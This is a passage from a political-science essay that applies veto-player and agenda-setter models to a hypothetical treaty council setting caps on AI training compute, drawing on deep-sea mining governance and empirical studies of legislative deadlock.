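The right to propose matters less here than in a single vote. If A made every proposal, the cap would follow A's ideal and reach 26.1 in the fourth year, 0.1 below the level C could obtain. The timing of meetings matters more. If the council met only in the first and fourth years, the existing cap would be 0.7 below A's ideal by the second meeting, so A would accept a cap as high as 26.8. That cap would allow four times as much compute as annual meetings would by then, although the cap would have been lower in the years between.

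### Holding back to get more later

C may therefore gain by waiting. Suppose A's ideal will rise to 25.5 next year and then stay there. If C takes 25.4 now, it can get 25.6 next year and no further increase after that. If C proposes nothing this year, the status quo will be 0.5 below A's ideal next year, and A will accept 26.0. C gives up 0.4 for one year and gains 0.4 in every later year.

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, study this choice by extending Romer and Rosenthal's agenda-setter model to two periods, with uncertainty about who will hold proposal and veto power in the second. A proposer has reason to hold back if the future proposer and veto holder are likely to want change in the same direction, and to push ahead if they are likely to deadlock. Buisseret and Bernhardt give the example of TheClean.org, an American renewable-energy coalition that opposed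 the 2009 climate bill partly because the public might think it had solved the problem. So if C proposed nothing for a year, that would be weak evidence that a pause was secure.

If A had the right to propose this year, it might try to pre-empt C by offering 25.5, more than it currently wants, so that C could get nothing further next year. Buisseret and Bernhardt see a similar motive in the British Conservatives' extension of the vote in 1867, which one historian credits with postponing further reform for nearly 20 years. But C also has a veto, and if it cared enough about later years, it would refuse A's offer and wait for 26.0.

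### Refusing an increase that looks good today

A has its own reason to look ahead, since C can block a return to a lower cap after bad news. Dziuda and Loeper's model gives an idea of how strong this effect can be. Here, its two policies are an old cap and a higher one. Two players must agree to switch between them, and in every period a random shock, such as a new safety result, changes how much each player values the higher cap.

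In one example, the keener player values the higher cap at 1 on average and the more cautious player values it at 0.01. The same shock, with a standard deviation of 1, shifts both values. Both players value next period's payoff at 95% of this period's. Their actual preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote differently 77% of the time. The cautious player supports the higher cap only when it values that cap at 0.8 or more, and the keen player gives the cap up only when its own value falls below −1.25.

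The default affects later periods only when the two players disagree, and whenever they disagree, the cautious player wants the old cap. It therefore defends the old cap even though it slightly prefers the higher one on average. A government that favoured scale-up could act like an opponent merely because another member was keener. The effect reinforces itself, since each player defends its preferred default more stubbornly when it expects more disagreement.

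This distortion disappears under simple majority rule on a single issue. B, the median member, can raise the cap this year and lower it next year, so it can vote on each proposal's present merits. The distortion returns when raising the cap and lowering it depend on different members.

That is a problem for one possible remedy for algorithmic drift, which is to require unanimity to raise the cap but only a majority to lower it. Dziuda and Loeper analyse such a rule in a three-member example. Applied to the council, their example has a median member who usually prefers the higher cap and a most cautious member who usually prefers the lower one. Under simple majority, the higher cap is in force 69% of the time in the long run. If members ignored the future, the asymmetric rule would reduce this to 55%. When they look ahead, the rule instead raises it to 99.96%, because the median member hardly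 ever votes for a reduction that the cautious member could then refuse to reverse.

The cautious member also becomes slower to allow an increase, so the old cap might last a long time. Once the council had raised it, however, the increase would be almost permanent. Dziuda and Loeper suggest that a US Senate budget rule may have a similar effect. The rule requires 60 votes to increase the deficit but a simple majority to reduce it, so legislators who might want to spend more in a later recession have a reason to oppose cuts in good times.

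Permanent rules can also do good. Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014), in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*, model two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and private transfers. In their model, a programme that continues until the parties change it leads to more spending on the public good than one that lapses unless they renew it. Both parties also expect to do better under the continuing programme if they are patient, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart.

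In Dziuda and Loeper's model, a permanent decision is risky because members may want something different next year. Bowen and colleagues instead consider the chance that somebody else will be in power next year, in which case a permanent programme limits what the new leaders can take away. On an AI council, Bowen and colleagues' argument fits the inspection budget better than it fits the cap. Every member benefits from knowing that the others comply, and an annual budget would let each year's proposer bargain over it. A treaty could therefore fund inspections permanently while approving increases in the cap for a year at a time.

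### One-year approvals

Suppose each increase lasts one year, after which the cap returns to 25 unless all three members approve a new increase. Member A no longer has to fear being locked in, but the cap it gets by refusing stays at 25 while its ideal cap rises, so it accepts larger and larger increases to avoid going back.

| Year | A's ideal | Cap with permanent approvals | Cap with one-year approvals |
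|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| 2 | 25.5 | 25.6 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 26.2 | 27.2 |

C makes the proposals in both cases. By the fourth year, the one-year approvals allow ten times as much compute as the permanent ones. The gap would be wider if A looked ahead and refused some of the permanent increases.

Suppose a serious accident in the fifth year lowers every ideal point by 1.1 from its fourth-year level, bringing A's to 25 and C's to 26.8. With permanent approvals, the cap stays at 26.2 because C vetoes any cut. With one-year approvals, A declines to renew and the cap falls from 27.2 to 25. Expiry thus makes a mistaken increase easier to reverse but also makes a large increase easier to obtain.

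Drafters could keep the first effect and weaken the second. If A made the proposals, the cap would follow A's ideal under either system until the accident. Alternatively, the treaty could forbid the council from setting a cap more than 0.2 above the previous year's, which would limit the cap to 25.8 in the fourth year.

Temporary arrangements do not always end. The Barnett formula, which the British government uses to adjust public spending in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, began in 1978 as a temporary measure, and Buisseret and Bernhardt note that it has been used continuously since. Developers with a one-year approval might build data centres and sign up customers, expecting the council to renew it. If A came to believe that returning to 25 was no longer practical, its power to refuse renewal would be worth much less.

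### Learning by trying

Council members might be unable to find out how larger models would affect them without allowing some. Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2010) models a group that chooses at every moment between a safe policy with a known payoff and a risky policy. Each member either wins or loses under the risky policy, and can learn which only while it is in force.

Under majority rule, a member faces two risks that it would not face if it decided alone. It may turn out to lose from the risky policy while a majority of winners keeps the policy going, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or it may turn out to be a winner while the others abandon the policy, which he calls winner frustration. In his main model, groups therefore give up on experiments sooner than a member with sole control would, and sooner than is best for the group as a whole. Requiring unanimity for the risky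 policy removes the loser trap but makes winner frustration worse.

A simplified version shows that the rule for ending a trial can determine whether members accept it. Suppose that a brief, free trial of a higher cap would reveal to each of three members whether it gains 1 a year from larger models or loses 4. Each has an independent 40% chance of gaining. If a majority then decides whether to keep the higher cap, a member gets the gain when it and at least one other are winners (probability 0.256) and takes the loss when it is the only loser (probability 0.096). Its expected result is 0.256 − 4 × 0.096 = −0.128 a year, so all three refuse the trial.

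| Rule after the trial | Expected yearly result if losers lose 4 | Expected yearly result if losers lose 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher cap lapses unless all three renew it | +0.064 | +0.064 |
| Majority decides | −0.128 | +0.112 |
| Higher cap stays unless all three agree to lower it | −1.136 | −0.176 |

Vetoes have opposite effects in the top and bottom rows. If the higher cap lapses without unanimous renewal, a cautious member can safely agree to a trial because that member alone can end it. If the higher cap continues by default, one member who gains can keep it in place even when the other two lose, so members refuse the trial even when the possible loss is moderate. Majority rule does best when losers lose only 1.5, because unanimity would then reject increases that benefit two members more than they hurt the third.

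Strulovici finds that a group could do better than under any fixed voting threshold if the number of votes needed for the risky policy rose over time on a schedule set at the start. This works because news in his main model consists of successes, so a policy that has produced few winners after a long time is probably a bad one. News about larger AI models might instead consist mostly of accidents, a case Strulovici also considers. Each period without an accident then makes the unharmed members more confident, and because they ignore the losses of those already harmed, they may continue the experiment for longer than is best for the group. A council could therefore be too reluctant to start a trial and also continue it for too long.

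Real voters may not behave as the theory predicts. In *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study based on a simpler model, groups using majority rule did better than groups using the theoretically optimal rule, which allowed no votes partway through the experiment.

Anesi and Bowen (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, are more critical of vetoes. In their model, a reform is either good or bad for the whole committee. One success proves it is good, and each failure makes that less likely. Members know in advance how much they would each gain from a success, and these gains differ. Members can tax the benefits and share them out, up to a fixed limit.

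If nobody has a veto, even a tiny amount of sharing lets the committee start and stop the reform at the best time for the group. The committee must be able to share more than a certain minimum to do this if any member has a veto. Otherwise, a veto holder with little to gain, such as A on the council of three, may block a worthwhile trial, and one with much to gain, such as C, may prolong a failing one.

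This seems to conflict with the top row of the table, where vetoes make a trial acceptable. The results differ because members in the table do not know whether they will win, so a veto protects all of them, whereas Anesi and Bowen's members already know who has most to gain, so a veto mainly gives them bargaining power. Governments would probably be between these two cases, since a state that hosts the leading developers can expect a larger share of the profits, but nobody knows where an accident would do most damage.

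### Learning by waiting

A council could also learn without raising the cap, for example from safety research on existing models. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) studies a group that can start an irreversible project now or vote on it again in a second period, when everyone knows more about how it would affect them. If the group could vote only once, simple majority would be the best rule on average. With the option to wait, the best threshold is between about 64% and two-thirds, and simple majority is worse than unanimity. For a council of fifteen, the best rule requires ten votes.

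A higher threshold guards against repeated attempts. A rejected project can be proposed again, and an irreversible one has to pass only once. If a harmful increase had a 10% chance of passing at each annual meeting, it would have a 65% chance of passing within ten years.

The figure of roughly two-thirds is an average over all kinds of projects, from those with trivial losses to those with losses far larger than the gains. When Messner and Polborn consider a single type of project with heavy losses, the best threshold is higher. Suppose a council of fifteen votes on a project that gives each winner 1 and takes 9 from each loser. With fourteen winners and one loser, the group gains 14 and loses 9, so the project is worth doing. With thirteen winners and two losers, it gains 13 and loses 18, so the council should require fourteen votes. By this argument, the best threshold moves closer to unanimity,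 which would give every member a veto, as the possible harm from a mistaken increase in the cap grows relative to the benefit of a good one.

Messner and Polborn also consider projects that the group has some chance of reversing. For these projects, the best threshold stays between about 64% and 75% rather than falling towards a simple majority.

### What a vote cannot undo

In Strulovici's model and in Anesi and Bowen's, the group can always return to the safe policy and find it unchanged. Strulovici acknowledges that this isn't true of some decisions, such as those about greenhouse-gas emissions, whose effects last long after a country cuts them. Training AI models also has lasting effects. If the council lowered its cap, developers could not start new runs above it, but they would keep the models they had already trained and remember the methods they had used.

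An approval that expires can therefore still have permanent effects. In the earlier example of a temporary increase, A's ideal was 25.3, and it could gain 0.2 by accepting a cap of 25.4 for one year. This was safe because the cap would return to 25 even if bad news lowered A's ideal to that level. But suppose the new models stayed in use for five more years and troubled A as much as a cap of 25.4 would. If the bad news came, A would lose 0.4 in each of those years, or 2 in total, so it should vote yes only if it thinks the chance of bad news is below one in ten.

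A trial would be reversible only if the approval covered the models as well as the training runs. The council could require developers to keep a new model's weights, the numbers that training produces, at monitored sites and to delete them if the council did not renew the approval. Inspectors would find it hard to prove that no copy had survived. If a developer published the weights, the increase would be permanent regardless of the approval's terms.

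None of these models includes a catastrophe so large that there might be no council left to vote. In Messner and Polborn's model, a voter can suffer only a limited loss in each of two periods, and the winners' gains can outweigh it. A catastrophe could also harm every member at once, so a voting rule that protects losers from winners would be of little help. The members would need to agree on how likely a catastrophe was before they approved the increase.

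Small steps reduce this risk only if there is some warning of danger. Suppose that models become dangerous at an unknown level of compute. Exceeding that level by up to 0.2 causes a recoverable accident, and exceeding it by more causes a catastrophe. If the council raises the cap by 0.2 at a time, the recoverable accident always comes first. If it raises the cap by 0.4 and the dangerous level is equally likely to be anywhere within that step, the chance of going straight to catastrophe is 50%. For the step of 1.4 that the council takes when it skips two annual meetings, the chance is 86%.

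Without such a warning zone, small steps would only postpone the catastrophe, unless researchers used the extra time to make larger models safer. Even a clear warning would achieve little if the increases were permanent, because C could veto a return to the lower cap.

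## Side deals, delegation and withdrawal under deadlock

A council can get out of a deadlock without changing its voting rules. Its members can pay a reluctant member to agree, a technical body can act when the council cannot, or a dissatisfied member can leave. In the council of three, suppose the cap has risen to 25.4 and stuck there because A (ideal point 25.2) wants it lower while B (26) and C (27) want it higher.

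### Paying a reluctant member

Suppose each member would pay $1 billion a year for each 0.1 the cap moves toward its ideal. Raising the cap to 26 would cost A $6 billion a year and be worth $6 billion a year each to B and C. If B and C together paid A $8 billion a year from the revenue of the larger models, all three could gain. A further rise to 27 would be worth $10 billion a year to C but would cost A and B $10 billion each, so C could not compensate both.

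With payments, the cap therefore goes to 26, as it would under majority rule, but A receives compensation. This assumes that all three value each step equally. If C valued each step more than twice as much as the others did, it could pay them to accept a cap of 27. Payments favour members that care strongly and have the money to pay.

C could also offer A something other than money, such as permanent inspectors in C's data centres. Suppose A would value the inspectors as much as a cap 0.5 closer to its ideal, while C would dislike them only as much as a cap 0.2 further from its own. The cap is now 0.2 from A's ideal, so in return for the inspectors A would accept a cap up to 0.7 above that ideal, or 25.9. C would gain 0.5 from the higher cap and lose 0.2 from the inspections. The permitted compute would roughly triple.

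The trade fails if A doubts that C will keep its promise. Once the cap has risen, C can veto any reduction, so it could expel the inspectors and keep the higher cap. If the deal set the cap at 25.7, A would gain 0.2 if the inspectors stayed and lose 0.3 if C expelled them. A should refuse if it thinks the chance of expulsion is above 40%. A clause that returned the cap to 25.4 whenever inspectors lost access would make the promise more credible, though C would keep any models it had already trained.

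Payments also give members a reason to block increases they would otherwise accept. When the cap was 25, A would have voted for 25.2 without any payment, but it could have refused if it had expected C to pay. B could pretend to be as cautious as A, since nobody can observe a government's ideal point directly. The problem grows with the number of vetoes. If fifteen members each demanded a tenth of the gain from an increase, their demands would add up to one and a half times the gain, and the deal would collapse although everyone could have profited from it.

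### What a technical body can do inside the core

Suppose the council has a technical secretariat that decides which operations count towards the cap. Developers often use an existing model to generate training data for a new one. If the secretariat ruled that generating this data did not count, the cap might rise in practice from 25.4 to 26.2. A would want to reverse the ruling, but B and C would refuse because they both prefer 26.2 to 25.4.

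The secretariat could not go much further. If its ruling raised the cap to 27.4, even C would want it lower, and the council would overrule it. If it cut the cap to 25, all three would vote to raise it. The council cannot overturn a ruling that keeps the cap inside the core, between 25.2 and 27, so the secretariat can choose among caps that differ by up to a factor of 63.

Under majority rule the secretariat would not have this freedom, because two of the three members would vote to reverse any departure from 26. Governments that insist on vetoes to keep control of the cap may therefore give more of that control to their officials. If E joined with a veto and an ideal point of 24.5, the secretariat's range would widen to a factor of about 316.

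The secretariat has this freedom only if its decisions remain in force until the council overrules them. If they lapse unless the council confirms them, as emergency changes do after 30 days in MIRI's draft treaty, any member can undo a decision by withholding its consent.

Tsebelis applies the same reasoning to courts and national agencies. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, when European governments decided by unanimity, the European Court of Justice advanced integration through its rulings. After the governments adopted qualified majority voting, the court became less active. He also cites Susanne Lohmann's finding that Germany's central bank was more independent when opposing parties controlled the two houses of parliament. Both findings fit the theory, although the European court might have become less active anyway once it had settled the main legal principles.

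Members who foresee this can try to restrict an agency with detailed rules at the start. Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that presidential systems do this, and so leave their bureaucracies less freedom than parliamentary systems do. Tsebelis replies that veto holders can write detailed rules only if they agree on the rules. When they also disagree about procedure, they tend to pass a vague law that leaves officials more freedom. On an AI council, the members might then fight over who ran the secretariat, since its head could choose any cap in the core.

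By contrast, if a tribunal had the last word on the AI treaty's meaning and could annul an increase as contrary to the treaty's purpose, the council would need the tribunal's consent as well as its members'. Tsebelis distinguishes courts that interpret ordinary laws, which a legislature can rewrite, from courts that enforce a constitution and so become veto holders themselves. French governments, for example, copied the Constitutional Council's exact wording into their laws so that the Council would not strike them down.

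### When a member would rather leave

Tsebelis expects that governments and regimes may fall when vetoes keep them from adapting, and some evidence supports this. He cites Paul Warwick's 1994 study of parliamentary democracies, which found that coalitions broke up sooner when their parties were further apart. When Warwick considered the characteristics of the government and of the parliament together, only the government's mattered. If treaty councils work the same way, disagreement among the states with vetoes would endanger a treaty more than disagreement among its members as a whole.

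When a coalition falls, the country gets a new government, perhaps with different ideal points. A treaty has no government to replace, so deadlock is more likely to lead members to withdraw or threaten to withdraw.

*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models threats to bypass the UN Security Council, where five permanent members have vetoes. If a superpower can act alone or with an ally, the other members may accept an agreement they would otherwise have vetoed, though the superpower usually does not get its ideal outcome. If the others are unsure whether the superpower would act alone, it may do so even when everyone would have preferred to avoid that.

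Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied this argument to Syria. The United States had threatened air strikes without the Security Council's approval, and Russia then agreed to a plan for removing Syria's chemical weapons, which the two states intended to put before the Council. This fits Voeten's model, but we cannot tell from one crisis how much the threat contributed to the agreement.

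The council of three can include an exit value, which is how well a member would do outside the agreement. If C leaves, competition among developers takes training to 28, which is 1 above C's ideal of 27. C also faces penalties for leaving, such as sanctions or lost access to chips. If those penalties are as bad for C as moving the cap 0.4 further from its ideal, its total loss outside is 1.4. Its loss inside, under a cap of 25.4, is 1.6, so it leaves.

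A would lose far more from C's departure. Training at 28 is 2.8 from A's ideal, so A would rather accept any cap below 28 than have C leave. If A makes the proposal, it can keep C in the agreement with a cap of 25.6. If C makes the proposal, it can get a cap of 27. Voeten's finding that a superpower usually falls short of its ideal suggests that real bargaining would end between the two.

Now suppose A wrongly believes that the penalty for leaving is 0.8. A would then put C's loss outside at 1.8 and treat C's threat to leave as a bluff. A would refuse any increase, C would leave, and training would reach 28. All three would have been better off with a cap of 26.

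C's ideal may also change. The table shows the lowest cap at which C would stay, first with its present ideal of 27 and then after a rise of 0.3, the yearly rise in the earlier example of repeated meetings.

| Price of leaving | Lowest cap if C's ideal is 27 | Lowest cap if C's ideal is 27.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25.6 | 26.2 |
| 0.8 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| 1.2 | 24.8 | 25.4 |

When C's ideal rises by 0.3, the cap it demands rises by 0.6, because the present cap becomes less attractive and uncontrolled training becomes more attractive. If the penalty for leaving is 0.8, C accepts a cap of 25.4 in the first year but leaves in the second if A still blocks an increase. A's veto would then have kept the cap unchanged only until the agreement broke down.

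This would not happen if a state lost more by leaving. MIRI's draft increases that loss by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. A has no comparable threat. If it left because the cap was too high, nobody else would have to train smaller models, unless the others depended on A for something such as chips or inspectors.

### Deep-sea mining

The dispute over deep-seabed mining shows how an activity can move outside an international body that has not agreed on rules for it. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It has been working on a mining code since 2000, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). The Authority has rules for exploration but none for commercial mining, which it has never authorised, so in practice a failure to agree prolongs the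 pause on mining.

The convention requires consensus, as the Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, reminded its Council in July 2026, so any of the Council's 36 members can hold up the code. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) reports that 46 countries had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause by the end of that month, while others wanted to start mining and complained about delays. Delegates made progress on protecting whistleblowers and on defining when a state effectively controls a mining company. They did not settle how to measure environmental costs, prevent monopolies or protect the rights of coastal states, and talks will continue in 2027.

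The negotiators are also discussing something close to side payments. The convention requires states to share the benefits of mining, and countries with mines on land want compensation for lost income. Some of these countries sit on the Council. But one delegate feared that mining would earn the Authority "little money", in which case it could not pay enough to win over the states that expect to lose.

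In March 2025, just before the end of a Council session, The Metals Company's US subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine under American law. The United States has never joined the convention, and its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allows it to issue its own licences. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up licensing, including in international waters.

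By late 2026 this route was open but no company had completed it. The US delegation told the Authority in July that it had approved no applications. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, later certified the company's exploration application, a step before approval. Two conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents the public was entitled to see, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), an account by one of the plaintiffs. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next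 Month* (2026).

Deadlock explains the company's behaviour better than the US government's. Two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company hold exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, and could have sought permission to mine under a finished code. Many of the Authority's contractors have spent less than planned on exploration and blame the missing rules. But the US government was not waiting for a code. Its licensing law is older than the Authority, and the executive order was meant to secure mineral supplies and reduce dependence on rival states. The government might have wanted its own route even if the Council had finished its work. The United States also did not belong to the Authority, so its action was not a withdrawal like Japan's from the International Whaling Commission.

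The company needed only one willing government outside the agreement, and no member state had to withdraw. It also kept its place inside the agreement, since the Council extended the Nauru-sponsored contract in July 2026. An AI developer might likewise move its training to a country that had not signed the pause. A council that considered only whether its own members were content could miss this danger.

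Deadlock has also made it harder for the Authority to respond. Its members agreed that mining outside the convention was a serious matter, but not on whether to ask an international tribunal for an advisory opinion. The two subsidiaries also challenged the Authority's inquiry into whether its contractors were meeting their obligations, taking the case to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. In July the chamber told the Authority to explain the procedure behind the inquiry. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the case as the first judicial examination of the legal limits on the Authority's discretion. An agency may thus still have to justify its actions to a court even when its members cannot agree to overrule it.

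Mathlouthi (2026) argues in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States would not escape its environmental duties by acting alone. Customary international law would still require it to prevent pollution and assess environmental effects in advance, and clouds of sediment would drift beyond any area it licensed. If so, leaving has legal consequences, but a company will take them seriously only if somebody can enforce them. This is a reason for an AI treaty to specify in advance the penalties for leaving, since the remaining council members could also deadlock over penalties if they had to agree on them after a member left.

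The outside route has not yet produced the concessions that Voeten's model might predict. Fifteen months after the executive order, the Council still had no mining code. One reason may be that the United States has no seat on the Council, and there is no clear offer that would make it give up its own licences. Members that oppose mining may also see little benefit in approving it themselves to stop someone else from mining. One veteran delegate told Tsioumanis and colleagues that mining might begin before the Authority had agreed on rules, which would have been inconceivable a few years earlier.

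### Rivalry and verification in an AI slowdown

Many people expect competition to end an AI slowdown in a similar way. A company that waits may lose customers and investors to one that does not, and governments face the same problem. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that if American laboratories slowed down while China continued at full speed, Washington could lose its lead in perhaps the century's most important technology. If Beijing restrained its developers but believed American ones were advancing in secret, it would have a strong reason to break the agreement.

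Wagman, the former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks two governments could slow down jointly without trusting each other. Neither government wants to lose control of systems that can copy themselves or help cause a biological catastrophe, so they could agree on early warning signs, such as rapid growth in research done by AI without people, and on which work to slow or pause when those signs appear. Perfect verification is impossible, she writes, but it would be enough to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that each side does better by complying.

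In the council of three, verification can keep C in the pause when C worries about cheating. Suppose the cap is 25.4 and the penalty for leaving is 0.8, so C loses 1.6 by staying and 1.8 by leaving. Suppose also that C sees a 30% chance that a rival is secretly training larger models, which would add 1 to C's loss from staying. Its expected loss from staying is then 1.9, so it leaves. If inspections cut that chance to 10%, the expected loss falls to 1.7 and C stays.

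Verification helps much less when C objects to the cap itself. If the penalty for leaving were only 0.4, C would lose 1.4 outside and would leave even if it were certain that everyone else was complying. Inspectors could warn the others that C was preparing to leave, for example by reporting that it was building new data centres, but they could not make the present cap more attractive to C.

Wagman's proposal partly avoids this problem because it asks the two governments to agree on when to pause rather than on a permanent cap. A government that dislikes a permanent cap might accept a pause that begins only when there are signs of danger. But someone has to decide whether those signs have appeared. If both governments had to agree that they had, the one that was ahead could deny the evidence and keep training.

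## Statistical tests of veto player theory

The predictions about the council of three hold only if real veto holders behave roughly as Tsebelis assumes. Most tests of that assumption use national governments, because researchers can compare many governments and count the laws each one passes. None involves a council of states that limits a dangerous technology.

### Labour laws in Western Europe

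In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), Tsebelis studied laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991. In parliamentary systems the veto holders are mainly the governing parties, so he measured how far apart they stood on a left-right scale. Governments whose parties were further apart produced fewer significant laws. The result held when he controlled for how long each government lasted and how much its views differed from its predecessor's.

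Tsebelis (2002) reports in *Veto Players* that countries with many veto players pass fewer significant laws than countries with few, but more minor laws and more laws in total. An AI council could likewise adopt dozens of decisions a year on reporting forms and definitions without changing the cap.

The theory also predicts how much law production should vary. A coalition of distant parties can agree on little, whatever the circumstances. A single-party government can pass many laws but may pass none if it likes the existing ones. Divided governments should therefore all have low totals, while united ones should have a higher average and much more variation. The theory can thus forecast deadlock with more confidence than change. If A, C and E held vetoes, the cap of 25 could not move. If only one state held a veto, whether the cap moved would depend on what that state wanted.

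In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) doubts that the labour-law result is impressive. On average, the most divided government passed only about one significant law fewer than a single-party government. The result is also not statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

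*Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, a larger study by Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, gives the theory only partial support. They collected about 5,600 reform measures from 13 countries, covering social, labour, economic and tax policy from the mid-1980s onwards. They found no support for the theory when they treated all governments alike, but found it among coalitions with just enough parties for a majority. Tsebelis had also found a stronger relationship in such coalitions. These coalitions need every party's votes, whereas a larger coalition can pass a law without one of its partners and a minority government needs votes from outside. The theory should therefore work best for a council like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, where neither member can outvote the other.

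### Budgets

Budgets can provide a better test of the theory than labour laws because the status quo is easier to identify. In some countries, last year's spending continues if parliament does not pass a new budget. Kathleen Bawn used last year's spending as the status quo in a study of West Germany. When the Social Democrats joined the government in 1966, spending on the items they favoured rose significantly. In 1969 they became the leading party in a new coalition, but this spending did not rise again. Bawn argues that their new partner, the Free Democrats, wanted lower spending and could block an increase.

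In a 2004 study, Tsebelis and Eric Chang examined how 19 OECD countries divided their budgets between 1973 and 1990. The composition of the budget changed more in countries with few veto players. *Budgetary Politics and Veto Players* (König and Troeger 2005) reports that Tsebelis and Chang also found the largest changes after a marked shift in government from left to right or the reverse. They took the parties' positions from two surveys of experts, but a party's general position is a poor guide to whether it wants more money for defence or for schools.

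König and Troeger used manifestos and government declarations to estimate positions on each item in the German budget from 1961 to 1994. Their veto player model predicts a change only if the positions of the new veto holders do not overlap with those of the previous ones. It explained the changes better than a rival model, in which coalition partners can change an item only if no other party has a position between theirs. They also found that, of the veto holders, the government was responsible for cuts and the parliamentary majority for increases. However, earlier laws and obligations fix an estimated 90 to 95% of German federal spending, so governments had little left to change.

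Other studies test whether vetoes preserve bad policies as well as good ones. Robert Franzese found that countries with many veto holders keep their existing fiscal position, whether that means high deficits, as in Italy, or low ones, as in Switzerland. This contradicted some economists' argument that many veto holders cause deficits because each demands a share of the budget. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries. Federal states, which tend to have more veto holders, continued to have low inflation in the rich world and high inflation in the developing world. Leibrecht and Scharler found that veto holders with differing preferences also made structural fiscal change less likely in 16 Western OECD countries.

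### Divided government in the United States

The best-known evidence against the theory comes from David Mayhew's 1991 book *Divided We Govern*. Under the theory, Congress should pass fewer major laws when one party holds the presidency and the other controls Congress, because the veto players are further apart. Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of major laws passed under divided and unified government.

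Tsebelis replied that the Senate's rules had hidden the effect. A senator can filibuster a bill indefinitely, and ending debate takes 60 of 100 votes, so 41 senators can block a bill. From 1979 until he wrote in 2000, the minority party always had at least 41 seats. A major bill therefore needed votes from both parties, even when one party held the presidency and both chambers. A president of either party was unlikely to veto a bill with that much support, and Congress could probably override a veto.

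This explanation is plausible, but Tsebelis offered it after the result was known. Also, Mayhew's data went back to 1946, but the 60-vote rule dates only from 1975.

A later study by William Howell and colleagues found that the effect of divided government depends on how important the laws are. Divided government reduced landmark legislation by about 30%, had no substantive effect on laws of middling importance and increased the number of trivial ones. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, cites these findings in support of his theory, and they match the European pattern for minor laws. But they do not fit well with his reply to Mayhew, because if the filibuster had made party control irrelevant, divided government should not have reduced landmark legislation. The filibuster may have reduced the difference between divided and unified government without removing it.

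### Constitutional amendments

In the 2021 article, Tsebelis also tests the theory on constitutional amendments in 94 democracies. He measures how hard a constitution is to amend by adding up the vote shares required in each elected body that must approve an amendment. Greece, for example, requires three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, which gives a score of 1.1. The average score is 0.88, and the average country amends its constitution about once every four years. Countries with higher scores make fewer amendments, but the score on its own accounts for only about 11% of the variation between countries.

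Tsebelis also tests the prediction about variation here. When he counts all amendments, constitutions with stricter rules are clearly amended less often on average, but letting variation shrink as rules get stricter barely improves the model (p = 0.23, so chance alone would produce an improvement this large 23% of the time). For the most fundamental amendments, the evidence is weaker for a lower average (p = 0.07) but very strong for less variation. Fundamental change is therefore consistently rare under strict rules, and lenient rules allow it but don't make it likely.

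The score does not include how far apart the veto holders' preferences are, so the study tests only part of the theory. Country experts rated each amendment's importance, and Tsebelis supplied the ratings himself where nobody replied.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton had earlier examined 790 constitutions and found that amendment rules had no significant effect on how often they were amended. A better predictor was what they called amendment culture, measured by how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis objects that this is not a measure of culture and that including it in the analysis hides the effect of the rules. He also points out that their sample included dictatorships, which can ignore their own constitutions. A powerful state might likewise ignore an AI treaty, and the treaty's voting rules would then predict little.

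### Majority voting in the European Union

The European Union is a closer parallel to an AI council because governments themselves vote in its Council of Ministers. The surge of measures after the Single European Act does not isolate the effect of majority voting, because by then the governments also wanted a single market. Comparing individual proposals helps to separate these two influences.

Heiner Schulz and Thomas König tested the theory in 2000 by studying how long European Union proposals took to become law. Proposals that needed only a qualified majority passed faster than those that needed unanimity, and proposals took longer when the European Parliament was involved. Both findings fit the theory, since majority voting removes vetoes and a parliament with real powers can add one. However, the governments had kept unanimity for sensitive subjects such as taxation, so some of the delay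 may have been due to the subject rather than the voting rule.

In a 2015 article, Christophe Crombez and Simon Hix studied the amount of legislation instead of its speed. They found that the EU legislated less when the range of policies its institutions could not agree to change was wider. This range depends on governments' preferences as well as on the voting rule. A switch to majority voting might therefore achieve less than Schulz and König's result suggests if the members whose votes decided the outcome still disagreed.

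The speed of lawmaking and the number of laws passed don't measure how far policy moves. For example, an AI council might take three years to approve a tenfold increase in the cap and three months to approve a trivial increase.

Unanimity does not always prevent large changes. Tsebelis notes that the EU changed its basic treaties four times in about fifteen years, even though every member government had to agree each time. Each treaty covered many subjects, so governments could trade concessions across them.

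### Choosing the veto holders and their preferences

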